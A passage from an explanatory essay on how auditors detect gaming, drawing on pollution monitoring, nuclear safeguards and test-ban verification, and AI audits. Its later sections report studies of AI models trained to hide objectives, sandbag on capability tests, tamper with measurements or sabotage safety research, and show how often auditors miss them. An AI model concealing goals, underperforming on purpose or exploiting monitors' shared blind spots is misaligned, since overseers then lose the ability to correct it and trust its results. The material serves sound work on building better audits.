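A cumulative limit works slowly, and it can't replace the limit on each audit. A company that overstates its score by 0.05 in one round out of 12 raises its average error by only 0.004. A company could also overstate its score before bidding for a contract and understate it afterwards to bring the average error back to zero. To catch that, the auditor would need to separately examine the rounds when a good score was most valuable.

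Pooling also won't remove an error that affects every audit in the same direction. If the auditor's software consistently scores one company too harshly, auditing more cases will only make a false accusation look more certain. The regulator would need to check the software against a more reliable measurement before tightening the tolerance.

### Tolerating missing data

Auditors also forgive missing records, since instruments break and staff fall ill. American air-quality rules typically let each monitor miss up to 25 per cent of its required readings in a quarter, and regulators ignore the missing days when they calculate the average.

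That allowance is large enough to hide a violation. Suppose the air contains 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 70 days of a 91-day quarter, and 30 micrograms on the other 21 days. The true average is about 16, above the annual limit of 15 that applied for part of the 2000s and early 2010s. If the monitor misses those 21 days, the recorded average is 12, and the monitor still meets the completeness requirement.

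In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for this pattern in monitors that were supposed to run every day. They started with one on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

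Mu and colleagues did not establish what caused that outage, but they checked whether the monitor also tended to stop when local officials expected bad air. They used the city's 21 public pollution alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88 per cent of days, but that rate was about a third lower on alert days.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, so they faced the same repeated-testing problem as auditors. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, chance alone would make about 68 monitors look suspicious, but about 159 did. To separate gaming from chance, they applied a statistical correction and looked for other patterns. The excess consisted of monitors that recorded less, rather than more, on alert days. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, which had 23 among its 86 tested monitors. Within the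 same state, a monitor was 64 per cent more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating an air-quality standard.

EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation: local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the peaks they were supposedly being prepared to measure. Their evidence identifies places worth investigating but can't prove what any official intended. Whatever the cause, the missing days made the air look cleaner. Estimates from neighbouring monitors suggest that fine particles at the suspicious sites would have exceeded 15 micrograms on 23 per cent of the missing days for which an estimate was possible.

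A regulator can remove the incentive to leave gaps in monitoring data by filling them with unfavourable values. The EPA does this in its Acid Rain Program for power plants. For example, when a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor captures less than 90 per cent of its hourly readings, the programme replaces the missing ones with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours. Mu and colleagues link the programme's near-perfect compliance record to this approach. For city air, they suggest a milder version that fills gaps with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites and treats high estimates as a reason to investigate.

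An auditor could treat missing AI records in the same way. The chatbot developer in the first example of an audit regime removed 60 failed requests as "faulty questions", which raised its refusal rate from 90 to 95.7 per cent. If the auditor counted every removed request as a failure until it agreed the question was faulty, the rate would stay at 90 per cent. The developer would then have a reason to keep good records and to challenge only the questions that were faulty.

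### Fixing the amount, the deadline and the detection probability together

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also has to tolerate some error. It can't account for every gram, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Its planning goals therefore set how much diverted material inspectors need to be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country might need for one bomb. The deadline is about a month if the plutonium is ready to use without much further processing.

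A hypothetical plant shows why the three have to go together. Suppose it processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a typical measurement error of 1 per cent of that amount, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they compare inputs with outputs once a year, the typical error is 80 kilograms. They would have to tolerate an apparent loss of up to 132 kilograms, and would detect a theft of 8 kilograms only about 6 per cent of the time.

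If they compare monthly, each comparison covers 667 kilograms and the tolerance falls to 11 kilograms. They would then detect 8 kilograms taken in a single month about 33 per cent of the time. More frequent checks help here because each check covers less material and so has a smaller error. Splitting a fixed sample of cases across more checks makes detection worse, because each smaller sample has a larger error.

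Monthly checks are still not enough for this plant. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft in the month it happens, inspectors would have to cut the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month for a year, which would barely affect any single comparison. Inspectors therefore also need cumulative tests, and they use cameras and seals because accounting alone can miss a slow diversion.

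A regulator of chatbots could set its goals in the same form. Suppose it wants a 90 per cent chance of catching, within six months, a developer that reports a refusal rate of 95 per cent when the true rate is 93, with a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest developer. If the only chance error is in the auditor's own sample, the regulator needs about 1,400 requests every six months. It could test them all at once, or test about 240 a month and pool the results. Either way, it would be equally likely to catch an exaggeration that lasted the full six months. But the pooled result would usually miss a drop to 93 per cent that lasted only one month, so a regulator worried about short lapses would need larger monthly audits.

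## What do several independent measurements add?

A larger sample makes a test more precise, but it can't expose anything the test doesn't measure. Suppose a chatbot's developer gives the auditor's account a stricter model than the public gets. The auditor could send 10,000 dangerous requests through that account without noticing the switch, but a channel separate from the test, such as one honest employee or a few real conversations, could reveal it.

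If each of K channels has a chance s of catching an act of gaming, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the auditee's chance of escaping them all is:

(1 − s)^K

With s at 0.5, one channel misses half of all gaming, two together miss 25 per cent and three miss 12.5 per cent. If the channels differ in strength, the auditor multiplies each channel's chance of missing. For example, if three channels catch 60, 40 and 30 per cent of gaming, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent.

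Extra channels also reduce the fine needed to deter gaming. If an auditee that is caught loses its gain and also pays a fine, and each channel independently has a 0.5 chance of catching it, the fine must exceed the whole gain with one channel but only a seventh of the gain with three.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) states the formula as an upper limit on gaming by AI assistants that earn rewards for tasks they report as done. The proof assumes that the penalty for a false report that is caught is at least as large as the reward it would have earned. The limit applies to all reports taken together, so false reports can make up a larger share of the accepted ones. If 90 of 100 reports are false, three independent channels that each miss half of the false reports accept about 11 of them along with the 10 true ones, so more than half of the accepted reports are false.

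Su also treats the choice of channels as a budget problem. Suppose an auditor has $60,000, which would buy either one channel that catches 60 per cent of gaming or three that catch 30 per cent each. Together, the three weaker channels miss 34 per cent, while the strong one misses 40. Su's method ranks channels by how much each dollar lowers the logarithm of the escape rate, then buys from the top of the list. This can go wrong when the auditor can't buy part of a channel. If only one weak channel is available, it still ranks first, and buying it leaves too little money for the strong one. An auditor with six possible channels can avoid this by comparing all 64 combinations.

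The simulation in the same paper gives the formula little support. Judging assistants on success alone, instead of on several measures, raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent. But the extra measures included speed and cost, which are weak evidence of whether a report is true.

### When one act defeats every channel

The formula fails if the auditee can defeat several channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose one act defeats every channel in 20 per cent of cases, and the channels work independently in the rest. The escape rate then becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − s)^K.

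| Number of channels, each with s = 0.5 | Escape rate if they are independent | Escape rate with a 20 per cent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

The escape rate never falls below 20 per cent, however many channels the auditor adds. With three channels, halving the common cause to 10 per cent would reduce the escape rate exactly as much as doubling the number of channels to six.

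Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the common cause occurs by chance. An auditee that knows about a shared weakness will use it every time. If fooling each of three channels separately takes an effort of 0.2, fooling all three takes 0.6. If a single act can fool all three with an effort of 0.25, adding a fourth channel with the same weakness doesn't make gaming any harder.

AI auditors face this problem when they use several AI models to score a chatbot's answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

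Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of votes:

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. If the correlation stayed at 0.39, adding more judges would never bring that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. The majority of a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of pairs. Kohli finds that the difficulty of the sentences explains little of this, although many of the sentences also divided the human readers.

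Buying AI judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds overlapping errors between two different kinds of AI judge.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that an average correlation also doesn't determine how often every channel fails together. Suppose three channels each miss half of all gaming, and no two of them have correlated misses. All three could miss the same act 25 per cent of the time, or never. The auditor therefore has to count joint failures directly, using cases where it already knows whether gaming occurred.

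### Where independence comes from

Measurements are more likely to fail separately if they track different physical quantities. Cotton in an air sampler lowers its reading but doesn't change a satellite's measurement. The data should also be stored separately, because anyone who can edit a shared database can falsify the readings of every instrument that feeds it. If the instruments have separate owners, no single manager can corrupt them all, but the owners may still want the same result. A factory and the local government that depends on its taxes can both benefit from a low pollution reading.

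China automated its air monitors and changed the route their data took to counter suspected local tampering. Automation began on different days in different cities, so Greenstone, He and colleagues could compare readings from just before and just after each change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of coarse particles (PM10) rose 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been about 26 per cent too low.

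Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result, which also held up when they adjusted for the weather in other ways. In satellite measurements, they found no jump across the full sample and a jump too small to matter in one part of it. The satellite data make it unlikely that the air itself became dirtier on the days when automation began.

In a working paper with the same title, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found larger gaps in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. A change of instrument could have raised the readings without any earlier tampering, but tampering explains the link with poverty more easily. The false figures may also have affected people's health, since online searches for face masks and air filters increased once the monitors were automatic.

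Automation protected the data after the instrument recorded them, but it did not prevent tampering with the air entering the instrument. The Xi'an station that had cotton in its samplers also transmitted its readings automatically.

### Four ways to detect a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a monitoring network that combines four technologies (CTBTO, *The International Monitoring System*).

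| Technology | Planned stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves through the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves through the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 supporting laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

The four technologies cover different places, so they don't provide four chances to catch every test. An underground explosion may register only on seismometers, which can show that something exploded but can't prove that it was nuclear. If gas escapes, radionuclide stations can help detect the test and show that it was nuclear.

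North Korea's first two nuclear tests show the difference between detecting an explosion and confirming that it was nuclear. After the first, in 2006, a station in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO reports that more than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test, in 2009. But its network found no radioactivity that it could link to the test, according to Physics Today's *The missing radionuclides from North Korea’s nuclear test* (2009).

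The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea kept more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material from escaping. It also raises the possibility that the country had instead set off ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test. More seismometers would not have settled whether the explosion was nuclear. After the 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia detected two forms of xenon, in a ratio that CTBTO (2013) found consistent with nuclear fission.

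The network's designers also tried to protect the data. Each station digitally signs its readings, and its equipment has devices that detect tampering. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, stations must operate at least 98 per cent of the time. American air-quality rules typically require only 75 per cent, which leaves much more room for gaps that hide unfavourable readings.

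All four technologies still share some weak points. They send their data to one centre in Vienna and depend on the same organisation's budget, so a budget cut could weaken all of them even if no one tampers with an instrument. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring effort.

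### When channels disagree

More channels also produce more ambiguous results. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. China denied it. Liang cites a scientific review that found this technique could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, far below the roughly 500 tonnes that the network can reliably identify.

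The network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but CTBTO (2026) could not determine their cause "with this data alone". A Norwegian seismic institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Satellite images didn't settle it either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The treaty provides further ways to investigate, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it. The parties to an audit can avoid such a deadlock by agreeing beforehand what happens after an unclear result.

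An audit with several channels also needs a rule for how many alarms justify an accusation, which Su's formula leaves out. False alarms add up across channels as they do across repeated audits. If each of K independent channels wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest auditees, together they flag 1 − 0.95^K of them, which is 14 per cent with three channels and 40 per cent with ten.

The table compares four rules for three channels that each catch half of all gaming. In the last row, a single alarm triggers a closer inspection, which independently confirms 90 per cent of gaming and faults 5 per cent of honest auditees.

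| When the auditor makes an accusation | Gaming caught | Honest auditees accused |
|---|---|---|
| After any one alarm | 88% | 14% |
| After at least two alarms | 50% | 0.7% |
| After three alarms | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| After any one alarm, if a closer inspection confirms it | 79% | 0.7% |

Requiring two alarms gives up most of the benefit of having three channels, because a single channel would also catch half of all gaming. The closer inspection keeps most of that benefit without accusing more honest auditees. If 10 of 100 auditees are gaming, an auditor who accuses after any alarm would catch about 9 of them but also accuse 13 honest ones. With the inspection, the auditor would accuse about 8 of the 10 and, on average, fewer than one honest auditee.

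The drawback is that 14 per cent of honest auditees have to go through an inspection. The calculation also depends on the inspection using different evidence from the first alarm. If the software behind that alarm also informs the inspection, the inspection can repeat the software's mistakes and seem to confirm the alarm.

### Which channels are available for AI?

A developer whose chatbot must refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests can cheat in several ways, and each measurement can detect only some of them.

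| Channel | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | How often the chatbot refuses new requests | The auditor gets a special version, or the model recognises the test |
| Model internals | Whether signs of a test affect refusals, and what abilities the model has but doesn't display | The developer supplies a different copy of the model, or the auditor misreads it |
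| Training and deployment logs | Whether the developer trained on the test questions, and which model answered the public | The developer alters or omits entries |
| Compute records | Whether the developer trained or ran a model it didn't declare | The records cover only known chips and don't show how the model behaves |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Deliberate schemes, such as an order to discard failed requests | Staff are afraid to speak, or nobody knows about the gaming |
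| Incident reports | Harm in real use that the tests missed | Reports arrive after the harm, and many victims never make one |

The first three channels share a weakness because they all usually depend on the developer to provide the real model and accurate records. A developer that substitutes a stricter model can defeat both the behavioural tests and the examination of internals. If it also controls the logs, it can make them match the substitute. The auditor can make substitution harder by testing through ordinary accounts and by checking that the model it examined has the same digital fingerprint as the one serving the public.

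Compute records can come from a cloud company instead of the developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a method it classes as novel. It also describes comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. These checks could expose an undeclared training run, but not a chatbot that refuses too few requests. Incident reports also come from outside the developer, unless users can report problems only through the developer's form.

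The multi-channel formula applies to employees too. If 20 engineers know about a scheme and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Their chances are no longer independent if the company threatens to dismiss anyone who talks, since that single threat can silence all 20. Honest staff may also have nothing to report, because a model can learn to game a test without anyone intending it.

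Auditors have also used the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming weaker evidence as models solve harder problems without writing any.

### How much access does an auditor need?

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading AI models could usually only send requests and read the answers (black-box access). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. White-box access lets an auditor retrain the model and examine its weights and internal activity. Grey-box access gives part of this, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. The paper also proposed "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

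An auditor with only black-box access can't study a chatbot's filter separately from the model behind it. If a chatbot refuses every request, the model might still answer them all with the filter switched off. Retraining the model can also reveal dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. If the developer owns the computers, the auditor still needs a way to check that the model is the real one.

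*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it provides direct evidence about the system and works whatever the system's internal design. But it describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is too strong. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) catalogues thirty documented cases of AI systems changing their behaviour in response to a trigger, much like Volkswagen's software. It proposes searching for triggers by changing one feature of the input at a time and looking for sudden changes in behaviour, but doesn't test this method.

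Black-box tests and examinations of internals are more useful together, because the test measures what the chatbot does and the internals may help explain why. But if both use the same copy of the model and the same questions, they are less independent than listing them separately in an audit plan suggests.

### Can disagreement reveal tampering?

An AI system might learn to corrupt several measurements at once. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to study this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). In one, short computer programs describe a vault that holds a diamond. A robber may remove the diamond, and three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, hard enough and labelled as a diamond. Some programs leave a hard rock behind and rewrite the code that reports shine and labels, so all three checks pass although the diamond is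 gone.

The researchers trained models to predict the measurements, then tried to identify the cases where every check passed but the diamond was missing. They had simple examples known to be free of tampering, but no correct answers for the harder ones. One method started with cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggested that someone had tampered with some of them but not all. It looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished those cases, then searched for the same pattern where all the measurements agreed, which could help reveal tampering that the checks had missed.

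This method beat simple alternatives on three of the four sets, including one of stories about an AI that deceives a financial auditor, though it was still far from perfect on the stories. It did worse than they did on the fourth set, which asked whether a program was correct or only passed its tests. That was the most realistic task, but the models struggled even to predict the measurements, and failed tampering left no strong evidence. The researchers had also planted the tampering in the examples, rather than using tampering that an AI had learned.

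A later paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studies what happens when an AI system searches for answers that a panel of AI judges will score highly. It proves that, without further assumptions, the scores alone, including any disagreement among them, can't identify an error that all the judges share. The auditor has to measure shared errors on the kinds of answers the system can find by searching, because judges that seem independent on ordinary answers may all fail on those.

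*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how contradictions among models' answers can establish a minimum for how much error they share, even if nobody knows the correct answers. But errors that are shared and consistent produce no contradictions, so this method can miss them. Agreement between channels is therefore strong evidence only if the auditor has another reason to think the channels fail independently.

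### Layers for checking international AI agreements

Researchers have planned combinations of channels in most detail for agreements between countries, where a government may help to conceal a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "largely independent" layers for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features in the chips, which record what they do;
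- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

To check a data centre's declaration of its work, inspectors rerun part of that work on computers they trust. They then use sensors to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If its power use implies 100 units of computing and the declared work accounts for only 70, the operator has to explain the other 30.

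Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once complete. But they expect a determined country to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve several problems, such as how to make tamper-proof enclosures. The three human layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that, until the technology improves, inspectors can often use physical access to data centres instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

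The technical layers can also all fail for the same reason. They cover only chips that the inspectors know about, so a secret data centre escapes all three. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on preventing cheating at known sites than on finding hidden ones. For example, seven would use on-site inspectors, while five would protect whistleblowers.

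Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous AI comes to require less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them. Shrinking a data centre therefore makes both satellites and whistleblowers less likely to reveal it, although the two channels have different owners and work in completely different ways.

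Sales records depend less on the size of the building. But when Epoch AI tried to trace the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, it could link only 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Tracking every new chip from the factory would keep that gap from growing, but inspectors would still have to find the existing chips whose owners are unknown.

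## What do red teams add that routine audits miss?

A routine auditor follows a plan, so an auditee that knows the plan can game whatever the plan leaves out. A red team acts as an adversary would and looks for failures outside the plan. For example, if a chatbot must refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests, a red team might try to get dangerous answers in ways that the auditor's questions don't cover.

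A red team can test the audit as well as the chatbot. With the regulator's permission, it could send the auditor a report with 60 failures removed, or connect the auditor's account to a stricter model, and see whether the auditor notices. Such tests help estimate the probability of detection, which deterrence depends on and regulators rarely know. A regulator whose auditors found three false reports last year can't tell how many others they missed.

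### Planting known violations

To estimate the detection probability, a regulator can use a seeded test, in which someone plants known violations and counts how many the auditor finds. (Planted violations can also expose an auditor who invents results, but here they measure skill.) Suppose the auditor finds all 20. An auditor with a 0.86 chance of finding each one would still get a perfect score about 5 per cent of the time, and a worse auditor would do so less often. The result therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a detection probability of at least about 0.86. If the auditor finds all n planted violations, the lowest detection probability that the test supports is:

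0.05^(1/n)

The formula changes if the auditor misses any, and the answer falls quickly.

| Violations planted | Violations found | Lowest detection probability supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 59 | 59 | 0.95 |

This uncertainty costs money because it calls for more inspections. The lender in the earlier example needed a detection probability of 0.20 to stop applicants from faking assets. If its inspectors find 10 of 20 planted fakes, the best estimate is that an inspection exposes half of all fakes, so the lender should inspect 40 per cent of claims. But the true detection rate could be as low as 0.30, in which case the lender should inspect 66 per cent of claims. If the inspectors find all 20, inspecting 23 per cent is enough even at the low end of the range.

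These detection rates apply only to violations like the planted ones. Suppose an auditor finds all ten altered reports but none of ten substituted models. The average of 50 per cent describes neither kind of gaming, and a company that knew the results would substitute models rather than alter reports. The auditor also mustn't know which cases are part of the test, or the result will measure how well the auditor works when watched.

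An auditor who flags everything will find every planted violation, so the tester needs to include honest cases too. Even an auditor who correctly clears all 20 honest cases in a test could have a false-alarm rate as high as 14 per cent.

### Finding a hidden objective in an AI model

AI researchers call one kind of seeded test an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a problem, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed using such games to validate audits. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to reward) and to keep that objective secret.

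*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated a model found the objective it had learned to conceal. This shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a detection probability as low as about 0.25, and all four teams were looking for the same objective.

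People can't play the same game twice once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high for other problems, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

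Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They varied how they trained each behaviour into a model and how they taught the model not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. Its average success rate across the sets of tools was 51 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

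The best tools also differed between the easy and hard models. On the easiest, tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the investigator's success rate on average. On the hardest, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation alone, partly because it followed false leads. An auditor who had tested tools only on the easy models would have chosen several that don't help with the hard ones, and nobody knows which type real problems will resemble.

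### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A developer may have to add safeguards if tests show that its model has dangerous abilities. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on those tests, could therefore reach the public without those safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their true ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to test whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

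The auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models.

The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which showed that it had been underperforming. The auditors also cleared one of the honest models. But they became less sure about the other underperforming model, which they had caught earlier, so their final score was two out of five.

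In later analysis, training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it worked better for removing underperformance than for proving it. A developer could therefore use it to measure what a model can do without first deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

Taylor and colleagues say the game is too small to estimate a detection rate. The game also tested a hard case, in which someone trains a model to fool the auditors. Accidental underperformance may be easier to find.

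### A harder test in 2026

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested whether auditors could tell when a researcher had deliberately reached a wrong conclusion. A human expert, standing in for a future AI researcher that might sabotage its work, carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions containing 33 planted flaws. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the full record of the work and help from AI, and they could run their own experiments.

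The auditors estimated the probability that each project had been sabotaged. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project received the higher estimate 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Individual auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17 per cent of the cases where they could have. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws.

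The results show that raising the detection rate can weaken deterrence. Suppose the auditors accuse any researcher whose work they rate at least 54 per cent likely to be sabotaged. They would accuse 51 per cent of saboteurs and 31 per cent of honest researchers. Because those rates are only 20 percentage points apart, Qazi's formula requires a penalty of five times the gain from cheating. If the auditors lowered the threshold to 30 per cent, they would accuse 82 per cent of saboteurs but also 73 per cent of honest researchers. The gap would shrink to 9 points, and the penalty would have to be 11 times the gain.

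False alarms matter even more when sabotage is rare. About half of the projects in the game were sabotaged. If only 1 per cent were, and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, more than 98 per cent of accusations would be false.

Some AI auditors did better than the humans, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the planted flaws on average and GPT-6 Astra 26 per cent, but there were too few projects to be sure they beat the humans. Adding auditors helped less than it would have if they had missed flaws independently. With half marks for partial answers, one human scored 22 per cent on average and the best answers from two humans scored 34 per cent, whereas independent misses would have given roughly 39 per cent. Even combined, the human and AI audits failed to fully identify 13 flaws.

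The saboteur also predicted, with moderate success, which attacks would be hard to catch. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the two attacks that the saboteur rated hardest. Two attacks are a small sample, but a real adversary would also choose the attacks it thought safest, so the auditors' average performance across all planted flaws probably overstates how well an audit would do against such an adversary. But the game may also have been too hard for the auditors, because the saboteur already knew the honest result of each experiment.

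### Covert tests at American airports

Governments have been planting violations to test physical security for much longer. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who searched him missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

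Seventy attempts are enough to rule out bad luck, because screeners who really caught more than about 11 per cent of such attempts would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing this badly. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the testers were ordinary auditors, which undercut the department's explanation of the failures. That September, the newspaper reported that investigators in a later round at eight airports blamed faulty technology, human error and the screening agency's own procedures.

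The TSA already knew about the problem because its own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The DHS inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his office had also found significant weaknesses in an earlier generation of body scanners in 2011. So a red team can reveal a failure for years without anyone fixing it.

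The response was faster in 2015. Roth (2015) testified that the head of the department summoned the agency's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results. The agency's acting director lost the job after the failures became public. But the public usually can't check whether security has improved. In the same November 2015 testimony, Roth said the results of the latest tests were secret. Publishing the weaknesses would help attackers, so if they are kept secret, someone else, such as a legislative committee, needs to see the results and demand repairs.

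### When the guards had seen the test

A red team exercise is also a metric, and the people it tests can game it. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In June 2003 its guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted two decisive losses, but the guards won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this affected their actions. The investigators concluded that the simulations gave away too much, because a guard who had seen them could identify the attack from certain early events, and that nobody should rely on the test results.

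Current and former guards told the investigators that such practices went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced less prepared guards with better ones, and kept extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had reportedly disabled the equipment that registered when they had been "shot". The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees it implicated denied giving guards secret information.

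The company that supplied the guards also helped to plan the exercises, and its fee depended partly on its performance. The inspector general questioned whether one contractor should do both jobs. The investigators also heard that, after learning about the standby guards in late 2000 or 2001, the company began having guards start exercises from wherever they happened to be, so that managers couldn't bring in extra ones.

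The manager noticed the problem only because a separate prediction existed. Auditors who use red teams can do the same by recording a prediction of the auditee's performance beforehand and investigating results that are far better than predicted as well as those that are worse.

The site had another leak in 2012. Friedman (2012) explains in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* that federal inspectors had come to examine the site's security after a breach that July. The day before guards were due to take a written test, someone found a copy of it in a guard contractor's patrol vehicle. The contractor's staff had also received the answers. Huotari (2012) reports in *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating, but questions testimony* that investigators found no evidence of intent to cheat but doubted what the contractor's witnesses told them.

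### Is AI red teaming just for show?

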